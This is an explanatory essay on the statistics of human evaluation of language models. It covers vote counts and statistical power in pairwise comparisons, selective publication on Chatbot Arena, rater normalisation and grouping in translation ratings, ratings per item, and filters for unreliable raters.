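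Suppose n people compare models A and B with no ties, and B's true win rate is ½ + δ, where δ is the preference margin. If the votes are independent and the models are close, the observed win rate has a standard error of about 1/(2√n).

A test at significance level α reports a difference when the observed win rate is more than z₁₋α/₂ standard errors away from one half. For the usual 5% level, z₁₋α/₂ is 1.96. If the true margin were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed margin would fall short of that threshold half the time, and the test would have a power of only 50%. For a power of 1 − β, the true margin has to lie another z₁₋β standard errors beyond the threshold, which means another 1.28 for 90% power:

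δ = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β) / (2√n)

Solving for n gives the number of votes:

n ≈ (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / (4δ²)

At 5% significance and 90% power this becomes n ≈ 2.63/δ², so halving the margin quadruples the number of votes.

| True win rate | Margin δ | Lead in Elo points | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power | Power with 1,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 70 | 196 | 263 | Over 99% |
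| 55% | 0.05 | 35 | 785 | 1,050 | 89% |
| 52% | 0.02 | 14 | 4,900 | 6,600 | 24% |
| 51% | 0.01 | 7 | 19,600 | 26,300 | 10% |

If a developer collects 1,000 votes comparing a new version with the old one, and the new version's true win rate is 52%, a significance test will miss the improvement about three times in four. It will miss a decline of the same size just as often, so a result that isn't significant is weak evidence that a change did no harm.

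Careless votes further increase the number of votes needed. If one voter in ten picks the wrong answer, a true win rate of 55% turns into 54%, and the test needs 1,640 votes instead of 1,050. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students rejudge samples of 160 battles, checking facts with a search engine. The students agreed with the original voters 73–83% of the time, and with each other 79–90% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo had won 81% of the original votes against a small Llama 2 model, but it won 89% and 87% of the two students' votes. It takes roughly a third fewer votes to detect a margin that much wider, but each judgment took the students three to five minutes. At that pace, the 6,600 votes needed for a 52% win rate would take 330 to 550 hours.

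Votes from the same person cause more trouble, especially for a company with few raters. If raters' personal win rates for the new model vary with a standard deviation of five percentage points, because some like its style and others don't, two votes by one rater have a correlation of 0.01. Even with this small correlation, ten such raters can never supply more evidence than 1,000 independent votes would, however many they cast, so they cannot reach 90% power for a 55% win rate. Forty raters can reach it with about 1,400 votes in total.

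Despite its many voters, the public site seldom has enough direct votes between two particular models. With 1,000 votes against well-measured opponents of similar strength, a model's score has a standard error of about 11 Elo points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of nearly 16, so one has to lead by about 30 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Detecting a 55% win rate with 90% power takes 1,050 direct votes. Reaching the same power through votes against other opponents takes about 2,100 votes for each model, four times as many in total.

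### How close real models are

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applied the formula to published votes from Chatbot Arena, where 34 pairs of models had at least 200 judgments each, not counting ties. The median margin was 0.321 (a win rate of 82%), which takes only 26 judgments to detect. Six pairs (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less. Their median margin was 0.072, which takes about 506 judgments to detect.

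Six pairs out of 34 are too few to establish how common such close contests are. Even if the pairs were independent, the true share could be anywhere from 8% to 34%, and they aren't, because the same models appear in several of them. It is also unclear whether the selection of pairs includes too many close contests or too few. Lee thinks clear-cut pairs attracted more votes, but Chiang and colleagues report that the site deliberately showed evenly matched pairs more often. For a pair with just 200 votes, a measured margin of 0.072 is also compatible with true margins from almost zero to 0.14.

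A developer comparing a new version of a model with the last one probably needs more ratings than these figures, because two versions of one product are usually closer in quality than two models picked from a list that ranges from hobby projects to GPT-4.

Lee also found close contests in other data. They made up 14.2% of 5,016 comparisons of computer-generated images and 41% of 66 pairs of code-writing models, even though voters could run the code before choosing. These shares are less reliable than they look because a comparison needed only ten judgments to be included. With ten judgments, the win rate has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so the data can't show which comparisons are really within ten points of a tie.

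The same difficulty affects Lee's advice to run a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, estimate the margin, and put it into the formula. In Lee's worked example, 50 judgments give a win rate of 56%, and the formula gives a required sample of 731. But the 95% interval for that win rate runs from 42% to 70%, so the true requirement could be 70 judgments or many thousands, and the older model might be the better one. A developer can avoid this by first deciding what win rate would matter for the release, say 52%, and then collecting enough votes to detect it.

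Lee discarded ties, which made up 11.4% of votes in the median pair and 21.1% in close contests. At the higher rate, a developer needs about 1,330 votes to get 1,050 decisive ones. Lee also tried counting each tie as half a vote for each side, which shrinks the margins. The requirement is still about 1,330 votes if the standard error accounts for half-votes varying less than wins and losses. Without that correction, the formula gives a much larger number, which is too pessimistic. A model that wins 55% of decisive votes is a smaller improvement for users if most comparisons end in a tie.

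To check whether votes were independent, Lee tested whether votes on the same prompt resembled one another and found no effect. The test was very unlikely to detect one, because more than 99.9% of prompts occurred only once for a given pair of models. The test also did not cover whether votes by the same person resembled one another.

### Fixed questions instead of visitors' prompts

A developer who can't afford more votes might choose prompts that bring out the differences between models. Lee compared Chatbot Arena with MT-Bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and writing. Experts had judged six models on MT-Bench, which gives 15 pairs. Lee concludes that MT-Bench widens the margins between models and makes differences easier to detect.

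The evidence is mixed. In random samples of 50 or 100 judgments per pair, differences stood out more clearly on MT-Bench than on Chatbot Arena. But MT-Bench had a smaller median margin (0.285 versus 0.321), and three of its 15 pairs were within 0.10 of a tie and needed a median of 1,878 judgments. The two sets also contain different pairs of models, so any difference in margins may come from the models rather than the questions.

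For pairs that appear in both sets, Lee measured how much the win rate varied from prompt to prompt. The variance was 0.102 on Chatbot Arena and 0.066 on MT-Bench, a ratio of about 1.5, which Lee gives as the reason curated questions work better. But almost every Chatbot Arena prompt had a single vote, so its "win rate" was either 0 or 1. The variance of such votes is p(1 − p), which depends only on the overall win rate p and cannot show how much the prompts differ. A variance of 0.102 corresponds to a win rate of 88%. The Chatbot Arena figure also includes all the disagreement between voters, which MT-Bench reports separately as 0.015. Adding this to the MT-Bench variance lowers the ratio to about 1.3.

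Using a fixed set of questions also limits precision. With a variance of 0.066 between questions, a win rate measured on 80 of them is uncertain by 5.6 percentage points either way when generalized to other questions of the same kind. On a site where each vote brings a new prompt, this uncertainty shrinks with every vote.

### Whether clever allocation saves votes

A developer could instead leave the prompts unchanged and collect more votes on the kinds of prompt where the models differ most. If there are four equally common kinds and the new model has a margin of 0.05 on each, every vote provides equal evidence, so the test needs 1,050 votes however the developer divides them. If the model has a margin of 0.20 on coding and none on the other three, its overall win rate is still 55%, but 66 votes on coding prompts are enough to show that the models differ.

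But the developer doesn't know in advance which kinds of prompt account for the difference. Lee proves that in the worst case, no strategy beats allocating votes in proportion to each kind of prompt's share of use by more than a constant factor. The proof uses the amount of evidence each vote provides, which is about 2δ² for small margins. If a developer gives one kind of prompt fewer votes than its share, the whole difference might lie there, where the votes would provide the least evidence of it.

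When the difference is concentrated in a few kinds of prompt, a two-stage search can help. The developer first collects a few votes on every kind of prompt, then collects the rest on the 10–30% that showed the largest margins. Lee simulated this strategy by drawing from existing votes. On MT-Bench, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%, with most of the gain in a few pairs. On Chatbot Arena, it brought no gain on average and sometimes lowered the chance.

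This is only weak evidence that differences on Chatbot Arena are spread evenly across prompts. For that simulation, Lee sorted prompts into coarse groups, for example by language, which would hide the contrast Chiang and colleagues found between Python games and film recommendations. Even a search that found this contrast would only show which model is better on certain prompts, and a model that is better at coding may be no better for the product's users as a whole.

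Chiang and colleagues tested a rule for dividing votes among pairs of models that favours the pairs whose win rates are most uncertain. Random pairing needed 54% more votes than this rule to estimate all the win rates with the same precision, but only 5% more to do so for the scores used to rank the models.

### Private tests and selective publication

Enough votes make one score precise, but the usual confidence interval does not account for the advantage a developer gains by collecting many scores and publishing the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million battles and 243 models in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. They found that some developers had tested many anonymous variants of a model at once, while the public saw a score only for the variant they released. Over three months shortly before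 the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 variants on the site and Google had ten.

Luck accounts for part of the advantage. Each score is the true quality plus a random error, and the highest of many scores tends to have a positive error. If 27 identical variants each receive 1,000 votes, the highest score will on average be about 22 points too high. A variant with a true win rate of 53% would gain as much.

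Singh and colleagues estimate a much larger gain, about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures follow from a spread of scores that the researchers chose. In its own simulation, a developer gained about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The standard errors above suggest about 14 points, so LMArena's estimate of the gain from luck alone is plausible. LMArena adds that the gain disappears as new votes come in after release.

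Singh and colleagues also tested this on LMArena itself. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the identical copies' intervals overlap and that the difference in their scores is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who may choose which score to publish benefits from that noise.

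In the second case the variants may really differ in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical comment, argues that the simulation of Singh and colleagues mixed such real differences with luck, and that part of a benchmark's job is to help developers find their best model. This is a fair defence as long as the votes measure what users need. Meta's entry in April 2025 showed how votes can differ from what users need. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 model was customised "to optimize for human preference". Collecting fresh votes removes luck from a score, but voters will still favour a model that its developer has fitted to their taste.

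Access to the votes and prompts may help developers with this fitting. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, shared 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses a model to grade answers to 500 fixed prompts, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain in human votes.

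LMArena denied favouring anyone and said all developers could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. Willison was disappointed that its first reply didn't address the main complaint, that companies could quietly withdraw variants that scored badly. Arena's April 2026 rules still allow this. A developer may test several variants anonymously and withdraw them, and Arena gives the results only to that developer. If the developer later releases a tested model, its score is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In 2025 the company promised to wait for 2,000 new votes if a developer had tested more than ten models, but the current rules give no number.

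### Two votes out of 57,477

A ranking can also depend on very few votes when nobody has tried to influence it. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They could not try every combination, so they estimated how much each vote moved the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones, and refitted the scores to confirm the change. In a published set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two swapped the first and second models, both preview versions of GPT-4.

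In each of those two votes, one of the GPT-4 versions lost to a model ranked below fortieth. Such upsets have an unusually large effect on Bradley–Terry scores, because a vote moves a score in proportion to how unexpected the result is. If a model has a 95% predicted chance of winning, a loss lowers its score about 19 times as much as a win raises it.

The researchers deliberately picked the two most damaging votes, and removing two at random would almost never change the order. Their result mainly shows how close the two leaders were. Similarly, removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games swapped the top two teams. On MT-Bench, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 human judgments. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's expert raters and careful questions may explain the difference. The experts are probably not the main reason, since the ranking was also fairly stable with a model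 as the grader, where changing the leader required removing 40 of 2,400 judgments. MT-Bench compared only six models, so its leader may have been further ahead.

The site's method already allows for some of this uncertainty. Chiang and colleagues rank a model below another only if the other's entire interval lies above its own, so models too close to separate can share first place. This is safer than ranking by scores alone, but Huang and colleagues still found leaderboards where removing a small fraction of votes ended a model's sole lead under an interval-based ranking.

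## Dividing a rating budget: normalisation, grouping and raters per item

Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public, but a company that pays for ratings usually has a fixed budget and a small team. It has to decide which rater scores which answers, how many raters score each answer, and whether to correct for harsh and lenient raters. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested these choices at Google in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, using machine translation, which already had experienced professional raters. They asked which design would give the same ranking of systems if someone repeated the evaluation.

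### Google's translation ratings

The material came from the 2022 round of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. There were 181 English documents, each with 15 translations into German and 13 into Chinese. A human translator wrote one of the translations in each language. Professional translators marked the errors in every translation and labelled each error as major or minor and by type, such as grammar or mistranslation. A fixed scheme turned these marks into a penalty for each segment, usually one sentence. The best German system averaged 0.81 penalty points per segment and the worst 2.96.

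Three raters scored every translation of a given document, from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese. This produced nearly 140,000 segment ratings. Riley and colleagues then used Kendall's tau to measure how similarly two raters ranked the systems. Tau is the share of system pairs that both raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

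| Rankings compared | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| On a single document (average) | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| On all documents that both raters scored | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.29 means two raters ordered about 65% of system pairs the same way, and 0.85 means about 93%. Raters who often disagree about one document can still agree on which systems are better, because many of their differences average out.

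The Chinese raters agreed least on single documents but most on the overall rankings. Riley and colleagues attribute this to the raters, but part of it may be because the Chinese rankings were averaged over far more text. The Chinese raters worked in two fixed teams of three, so two teammates had about 90 documents in common. The German raters rotated through seven groups of documents, and two who overlapped shared only 25 to 52 documents, each cut to its first ten segments.

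### Stable ranking probability

Nobody knows the true ranking of the systems, so the researchers measured whether a design would repeat its own results. Their stable ranking probability covers a set of studies with the same design:

SRP = share of ordered pairs (study 1, study 2) in which every significant difference in study 1 has the same direction in study 2

Suppose that system A is significantly ahead of B and C in two studies. In study 1, B is slightly but not significantly ahead of C, while in study 2, C is significantly ahead of B. The pair is stable if study 1 comes first, because every significant difference in study 1 holds in study 2, but not if study 2 comes first, because C's significant lead over B becomes a small deficit. Only one of the two orderings is stable, so the SRP of these studies is 50%.

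The measure is strict because fifteen systems form 105 pairs, and one reversal among the significant differences makes the whole comparison count as a failure. If a study had 60 significant differences and each had an independent 99% chance of repeating, all 60 would repeat only 55% of the time.

SRP also counts a study that finds no significant differences as perfectly stable, because there is no finding for another study to contradict. This hardly affects the translation data, where some systems were so far apart that almost every study found a significant difference. But a company comparing two similar versions of one model could get a high SRP just by collecting too few ratings.

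Riley and colleagues simulated the repetitions. For most designs they drew 250 smaller studies from the existing ratings, for instance by picking one of the three raters for each document. They compared only studies of the same documents, because developers usually keep their test set fixed, so the results don't include variation from the choice of documents. With three ratings to pick from, two simulated studies share about a third of their ratings, so real repetitions with new ratings would probably agree less often. The simulations are therefore better evidence of which designs are more stable than of how stable each design is.

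### One rater for all versions of an answer

How the translations were grouped had the clearest effect. Riley and colleagues recommend having one rater score all systems' translations of the same document, one at a time. In German, this roughly doubled the SRP compared with assigning translations to raters without any rule, regardless of the number of documents. When each rater scored equally many translations from every system but of different documents, the SRP fell between the two.

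Without grouping, a harsh rater can score more of one system's translations than another's. In an invented example, two systems are equally good, and a harsh rater gives them 1.5 penalty points on average while a lenient one gives 0.9. If the harsh rater scores 60% of one system's translations and 40% of the other's, and the lenient rater scores the rest, the systems average 1.26 and 1.14. This gap of 0.12 comes entirely from how the raters were assigned, and it is as large as the gap between third and sixth place in Google's German ranking.

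Giving every rater the same number of translations from each system would remove this gap. Grouping by document also removes effects that depend on the text, such as a rater's strict views on style in one subject area, because those views then affect all systems alike. The equivalent for a chat assistant is a paired design, in which one person scores both versions' answers to a prompt.

### Equal workloads

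Many rating platforms let people take on as much work as they like, so a few fast raters can end up producing most of the data. To study the effect, Riley and colleagues varied how evenly the work was divided. They measured evenness by normalised entropy, where p is each rater's share of the work and R the number of raters:

Evenness = −Σ p log p / log R

It is 1 if everyone does the same amount and 0 if one person does everything. If two of six raters split all the work equally, it is log 2 / log 6, or about 0.39.

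Equal workloads gave the most stable rankings in German, but very unequal workloads did in Chinese. Riley and colleagues explain this by the pattern of agreement among raters. In the most unequal Chinese studies, one rater scored nearly all of each team's documents, and it hardly mattered which rater that was because any of the three would have reached much the same overall ranking. With equal workloads, each rater saw a smaller part of the data, and disagreements about single documents had more influence.

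This explanation isn't fully convincing, because random disagreements about single documents should average out over the whole set no matter who does the rating. The simulation may have contributed to the result. When one rater from each of two three-person teams does all the team's work, only nine pairs are possible, so about one repetition in nine used the same two people and almost the same ratings, an advantage that a real repetition would not have.

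The researchers still recommend equal workloads, with clear guidelines and training to reduce disagreement. A ranking that depends on two people's taste may also change when one of them leaves.

### Correcting for harsh and lenient raters

Normalisation can correct scores after the ratings have been collected. It resembles the rescaling of rewards during training, but adjusts for raters instead of prompts. Riley and colleagues compared three normalisation methods with unadjusted scores. In the formulas, x is a score, m is the rater's own average, s is the standard deviation of the rater's scores, and M is the average score across the whole study.

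- **Mean normalisation:** x × M / m. Every rater ends up with the same average.
- **Error-count normalisation:** x × (M / m) × (errors the rater marked / average number per rater), for raters with equal workloads. A rater who finds more errors keeps a higher average, on the theory that experts rarely mark false errors but often overlook real ones.
- **Z-score normalisation:** (x − m) / s. Every rater ends up with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

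Suppose two raters score the same three translations. The harsh one marks ten errors in total and the lenient one six.

| Method | Harsh rater's scores | Lenient rater's scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 6, 8 | 0, 2, 4 |
| Mean | 2.67, 4, 5.33 | 0, 4, 8 |
| Error count | 3.33, 5, 6.67 | 0, 3, 6 |
| Z-score | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

The raters agree on how far apart the translations are, but the harsh one adds four penalty points to each. Mean normalisation equalises the averages by multiplying, which leaves the lenient rater's scores spread three times as widely as the harsh rater's and gives the lenient rater three times the influence on the ranking. Multiplying would be right if the harsh rater doubled every penalty instead, and z-scores work in both cases.

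In Google's data, z-scores gave the most stable rankings, but the gain was mostly small when translations were grouped and workloads were equal. It was much larger in badly designed studies. When translations were not grouped, z-scores improved stability significantly and mean normalisation slightly less, while error counts helped little. In Chinese, normalisation could make up for the lack of grouping. When workloads were very unequal, z-scores helped in both Chinese and German, though the German rankings were still less stable than with equal workloads.

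Z-scores help most when the study design is poor. If the same rater scores both systems on the same documents, the rater's harshness cancels in the comparison, and only dividing by the standard deviation still matters, since it prevents raters who use a wide range of scores from dominating the result. Without this grouping, subtracting each rater's mean also helps, because it removes the effect of harshness that fell unevenly on the systems, which caused the spurious gap of 0.12 in the earlier example.

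### When normalisation erases a real difference

Z-score normalisation is appropriate only if raters' averages differ because of the raters and not because of the systems they scored. Suppose one rater scores only system A and gives it 1 penalty point on average, while another scores only system B and gives it 3. Either B is worse or its rater is harsher. Z-score normalisation sets both averages to zero, so any real difference in average quality between A and B is lost.

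*On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) describes milder forms of this problem. Raters in the competition had scored translations from 0 to 100, higher being better. If a rater's four scores are 25, 50, 50 and 75, a translation with 50 points gets a z-score of 0. If one of the other translations is replaced with a terrible one, so that the scores are 0, 25, 50 and 75, the same 50 points become 0.39. If it is replaced with an excellent one instead, giving 25, 50, 75 and 100, they become −0.39. A system therefore gets higher z-scores when the other translations its raters score are worse.

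To check whether this had affected real rankings, Knowles recalculated results from 2018 to 2020 without the ratings of human translations. Removing these ratings should not have changed how the machine systems compared with one another. The groups of statistically indistinguishable systems changed in only 1 of 21 rankings when raters had scored separate sentences, but in 12 of 25 when they had scored sentences within whole documents.

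Nearly every batch of separate sentences had included all the systems. A batch of documents was limited to 100 segments and often had room for only some systems, so some shared more batches with the human translators than others did. Most of the changes in ranking were small, such as two close systems swapping places. But in the 2020 Chinese to English ranking, VolcTrans had been significantly ahead of all other systems, and it lost that position when Knowles lowered the human translators' scores without changing VolcTrans's.

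A company that evaluates a new model every month could make a similar mistake by calculating z-scores separately for each month. The average would then be zero every time, even if the models had improved. Knowles suggests having every rater score the same calibration set and using each rater's average and standard deviation on that set to correct later scores. This separates a rater's harshness from the quality of the material, though Knowles warns that raters may behave differently on a calibration set than on their other work.

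### One rating or two

Riley and colleagues also compared rating each translation once with rating half as many documents twice, at the same cost. One rating per translation gave consistently more stable rankings in both languages. They drew new documents for every simulated study because each translation had only three ratings to pick from. Two double-rated studies of the same documents would have shared twice as many ratings as two single-rated ones, making the comparison unfair.

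This follows from the variance formula for a mean score. Suppose the gap between two systems has a variance of 0.5 across documents, and the rater's verdict on each document adds a variance of 0.8.

- **400 documents rated once:** (0.5 + 0.8) / 400 = 0.0033
- **200 documents rated twice:** (0.5 + 0.8/2) / 200 = 0.0045

For estimating an average score on a fixed budget, one rating per document is better than two, provided that a new document costs no more than a second rating of an old one. A second rating halves the variance from raters' verdicts on each document, but halving the number of documents cancels that gain and doubles the variance from the choice of documents. One rating is therefore better whichever variance is greater, although Riley and colleagues write that the best choice depends on this. A company still needs more than one rater on some documents to measure agreement between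 raters.

The advice does not extend to scores for individual answers. Riley and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single translation needed at least 15 ratings from untrained crowdworkers for a reliable score. An average over hundreds of answers can be precise even when the individual scores are unreliable.

A developer with many candidate models can also save ratings by concentrating them on the models that seem strongest. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) have raters score every model on a few items, then choose each further model to rate with a probability proportional to 1/rank. With 15 models, the current leader gets about 30% of the further ratings and the last one 2%. In simulations with WMT data, this ranked the top models more accurately than splitting the ratings equally.

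The leaders then have scores on items that the others lack, and those items may be harder. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers treat each score as a sum:

Score = quality of the model + difficulty of the item + random error

They estimate the first two parts from the existing ratings, fill in the missing scores, and average every model's scores over the same items. The equation has no term for the rater. Later ratings go mainly to the leading models, so if harsh raters give most of them, those models may look worse than they are.

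### The opposite advice for subjective judgments

Translators broadly agree on what counts as an error, but people disagree much more about whether a comment is toxic or a chatbot's reply is offensive. For such questions, researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology recommend many ratings per item.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons of two models that try to judge items as people would. For each item, the simulator draws the share of people who would give each possible response from distributions fitted to real data. It then generates K human responses and K responses from each model. Model A follows the human shares exactly, while in the main results 30% of model B's response pattern is random noise. The researchers tried budgets (items times K) from 100 to 50,000 and values of K from 1 to 500 to find the smallest budget that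 showed A to be better at the 5% level.

The answer depended on how they scored the models. Accuracy compares only the majority response, so a model counts as correct on a comment that 60% of people and 90% of its own responses call toxic. Total variation adds up the absolute differences between the human and model shares for each label, here |0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6, and averages this sum over the items.

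| Judgment | Accuracy: budget (K) | Total variation: budget (K) | Items in the total variation design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) | 8 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) | 6 |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) | 7 |
| Point of view in tweets about jobs | 250 (1) | 250 (40) | 6 |
| Job changes mentioned in tweets | 500 (100) | 250 (240) | 1 |

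With accuracy as the metric, one or two responses per item were best in four of the five cases. More responses make the majority clearer, so a slightly flawed model usually has the same majority as a perfect one and their accuracy no longer differs. With total variation as the metric, the best designs had between 40 and 240 responses per item.

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for a wider audience, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, that more than ten are often necessary, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if a developer divides them well. However, the advice to use more raters depends on the statistical goal. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval for total variation instead of the lowest p-value, the best designs had only one to eight responses per item.

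In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) ran similar simulations for ratings on a numerical scale. They fitted the simulator to seven datasets, including tweets about Brexit, abusive chats and product reviews. Model A again matched the human raters, while model B's average on each item was off by a random amount. The main measure was the mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean score for an item and the human mean. They found that five to ten responses per item were too few. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 per item, or 25,000 human ratings in all.

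For the same size of error in model B, the smallest sufficient budget was 2,000 responses for toxic comments and 100,000 for the Brexit tweets. When Homan and colleagues halved the error, no budget they tried was enough for the Brexit tweets. They also conclude that a metric counting the items on which each model comes closer to the human mean benefits more from extra items than from extra responses per item. Their results only partly support this, because at the larger error 100 responses per item were best for six of the seven datasets.

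Most of these datasets had only three to six ratings per item, too few to show how opinions on a single item are distributed, so the researchers assumed a bell curve. Their results for 25 or 100 raters per item are therefore extrapolations.

Both simulations treat every response as coming from a new person. The 2026 study by Pandita and colleagues, which resampled real ratings, found that keeping track of raters across items can raise the best number of ratings per item for some measures. For 350 chatbot conversations that all 123 raters had judged for safety, the best number for mean absolute error rose from 40 to 100 when the calculation kept the same raters for all conversations. For toxic comments rated in batches, it rose from 9 to 20, and the necessary budget rose from 500 to 1,000.

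The result for the conversations doesn't separate the effect of more ratings per item from the effect of more raters overall, because the two numbers are the same when every rater judges every item. Part of the benefit probably comes from having more raters, which a developer can also get with one rating per item. The toxicity figures are also weakened because only five people had judged each comment, so designs with 9 or 20 ratings used some people's ratings more than once.

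### Why the recommendations differ

When a developer averages noisy scores over many prompts, ratings that are too high on some prompts cancel ratings that are too low on others. Measures of distance can't cancel this way because they are never negative.

In this example, exactly half of all people consider a comment toxic. A perfect model calls it toxic in half of its responses, and a flawed model does so in 60%. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's share of "toxic" responses and the human share when both are estimated from a limited number of responses.

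| Responses per item, from people and from each model | Perfect model | Flawed model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 10.5 | 4.9 |

With five responses, chance alone puts the perfect model almost 25 points from the human share and nearly hides the other model's flaw. Adding responses widens the 1.1-point difference, whereas adding more comments of this kind only makes the measurement of it more precise.

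The simulations also favour fewer items because they create the worse model, B, by adding noise to every item, so it is never truly better than model A on any of them. This is why eight comments, or even a single tweet, could be enough to tell the models apart. Two real versions of an assistant are each better at some requests, so the result of a test with eight prompts would mostly depend on which prompts the developer had picked. In Google's translation data, which came from real systems and documents, adding more documents helped more than adding second ratings.

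The ratings also serve different purposes. The translators judged the systems' output, so a new system needs new ratings. In the simulations of subjective tasks, human responses form an answer key that a developer can reuse for every later model, which makes a hundred ratings per item easier to justify. Homan and colleagues say their method could be adapted to ratings of generated text, but they did not test this.

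Even studying the range of opinions does not always require many ratings per item. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), a study of predicting how a panel of raters will label conversations for emotion, used simulations to compare spreading a fixed budget evenly over the items with concentrating it on fewer of them. Spreading was better in all 15 comparisons, significantly so in 14. Extra labels on the same item had diminishing returns. In one dataset, the first extra label reduced the prediction error by 0.58 units and the next by 0.22. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that also favours more items when the budget is large, under particular assumptions about two-way comparisons.

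A company that wants to know whether its new version is better on average should therefore pair its ratings and spread them over as many prompts and raters as it can. If it also wants to know how opinion is divided, it needs repeated ratings of the same answer. For example, if 2% of ratings are objections, everyone may object to the same 2% of answers, or a tenth of people may object to the same fifth of answers. One rating per answer can't distinguish these cases. With two raters per answer, both would object to 2% of answers in the first case but only 0.2% in the second.

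## Filtering out inconsistent raters, and what it does to the result

A rater who objects to an answer that everyone else accepts may hold a minority opinion or may not have read the answer. Normalisation doesn't separate these cases because it only rescales each rater's scores. Many developers therefore remove raters they consider unreliable before computing results. Removing them changes what the average measures, as dropping prompts during training does, because the remaining raters may hold different opinions from those removed.

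### What the usual filters catch

| Filter | Error it catches | Honest rater it may remove |
|---|---|---|
| Attention check, such as an instruction to tick a certain box | Clicking without reading | A careful rater who slips once |
| Item with a known answer | Misunderstanding the task | Someone whose reading of the item is defensible but unforeseen |
| Repeated item | Random or careless verdicts | Someone torn between two answers |
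| Agreement with the majority | Random verdicts, misread guidelines | Someone with a minority opinion |
| Minimum time | Rushing | A fast, experienced rater |

Attention checks usually remove few people. Kraus and Kroll asked crowdworkers whether questions from a public dataset called for a subjective answer, and dropped 6 of 86 recruits for failing a control question. The other 80 agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21), but Kraus and Kroll kept them all because they expected people to differ on such a question.

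Checking raters with repeated items requires extra ratings. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart, with 15–20 repeats per rater. In its example, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgments adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. The added cost is small, but so few repeats give an imprecise measure of each rater's consistency. Suppose a developer keeps raters who give the same verdict on at least 14 of 20 repeats. A rater who repeats their verdict 80% of the time in the long run would still fail about one time in eleven, and one who does so 60% of the time would pass one time in four. The filter would also never remove a rater who gives every answer 70 points.

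Filtering raters by agreement with the majority is the method most likely to remove honest ones. Suppose all raters share a view on 60 of 100 items, but the same 20% of them disagree with the rest on the other 40. If everyone follows their own group's view 90% of the time, a member of the majority agrees with the majority verdict on 90 items and a member of the minority on only 58. Someone who picks one of two verdicts at random agrees on about 50. A cut-off at 60 removes the whole minority along with the raters who answer at random.

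Real data show the same problem. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) compared several ways of finding spammers in subjective tasks. Many were about equally accurate, but some were far more likely to remove honest raters who disagreed. Most real spammers gave a similar mix of answers to good raters, and the few that the methods could reliably identify tended to repeat one answer. Removing the most erratic raters can therefore remove the wrong people. *NUTMEG* (2025) proposes estimating the answers of different groups of raters separately, and its simulations show that standard models of rater quality can score a minority's consistent disagreement as poor work. The method still needs enough minority raters on each item to distinguish their opinions from spam.

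### Raters who paste in a chatbot's answers

The older filters are designed to catch raters who answer too fast, at random or wrongly, and a rater who consults a chatbot may do none of these. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 crowdworkers about drones in mid-2025 and recorded when they copied or pasted text. They suspected chatbot use by 8% of participants on Prolific, a site for recruiting paid research participants, and by 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Each figure is based on about 50 people, so the 8% represents four people.

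Suspected chatbot users took a median of 607 seconds, against 372 for the others, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. A minimum completion time would not have caught most of them. Yet *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) found that 28 of 44 researchers who had noticed chatbot answers in their data named unusually fast completion as a sign.

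A comprehension question worked somewhat better for Xu and Malkin. Only 67% of suspected chatbot users got it right, against 91% of the others. Chatbots can answer it easily, so the suspected users may have clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. But filtering on this question would have removed about 15 suspected users and 14 other people, and left 31 suspected users in the data. Suspected users' written answers also resembled one another more than other people's did, so a filter based on agreement could even favour them.

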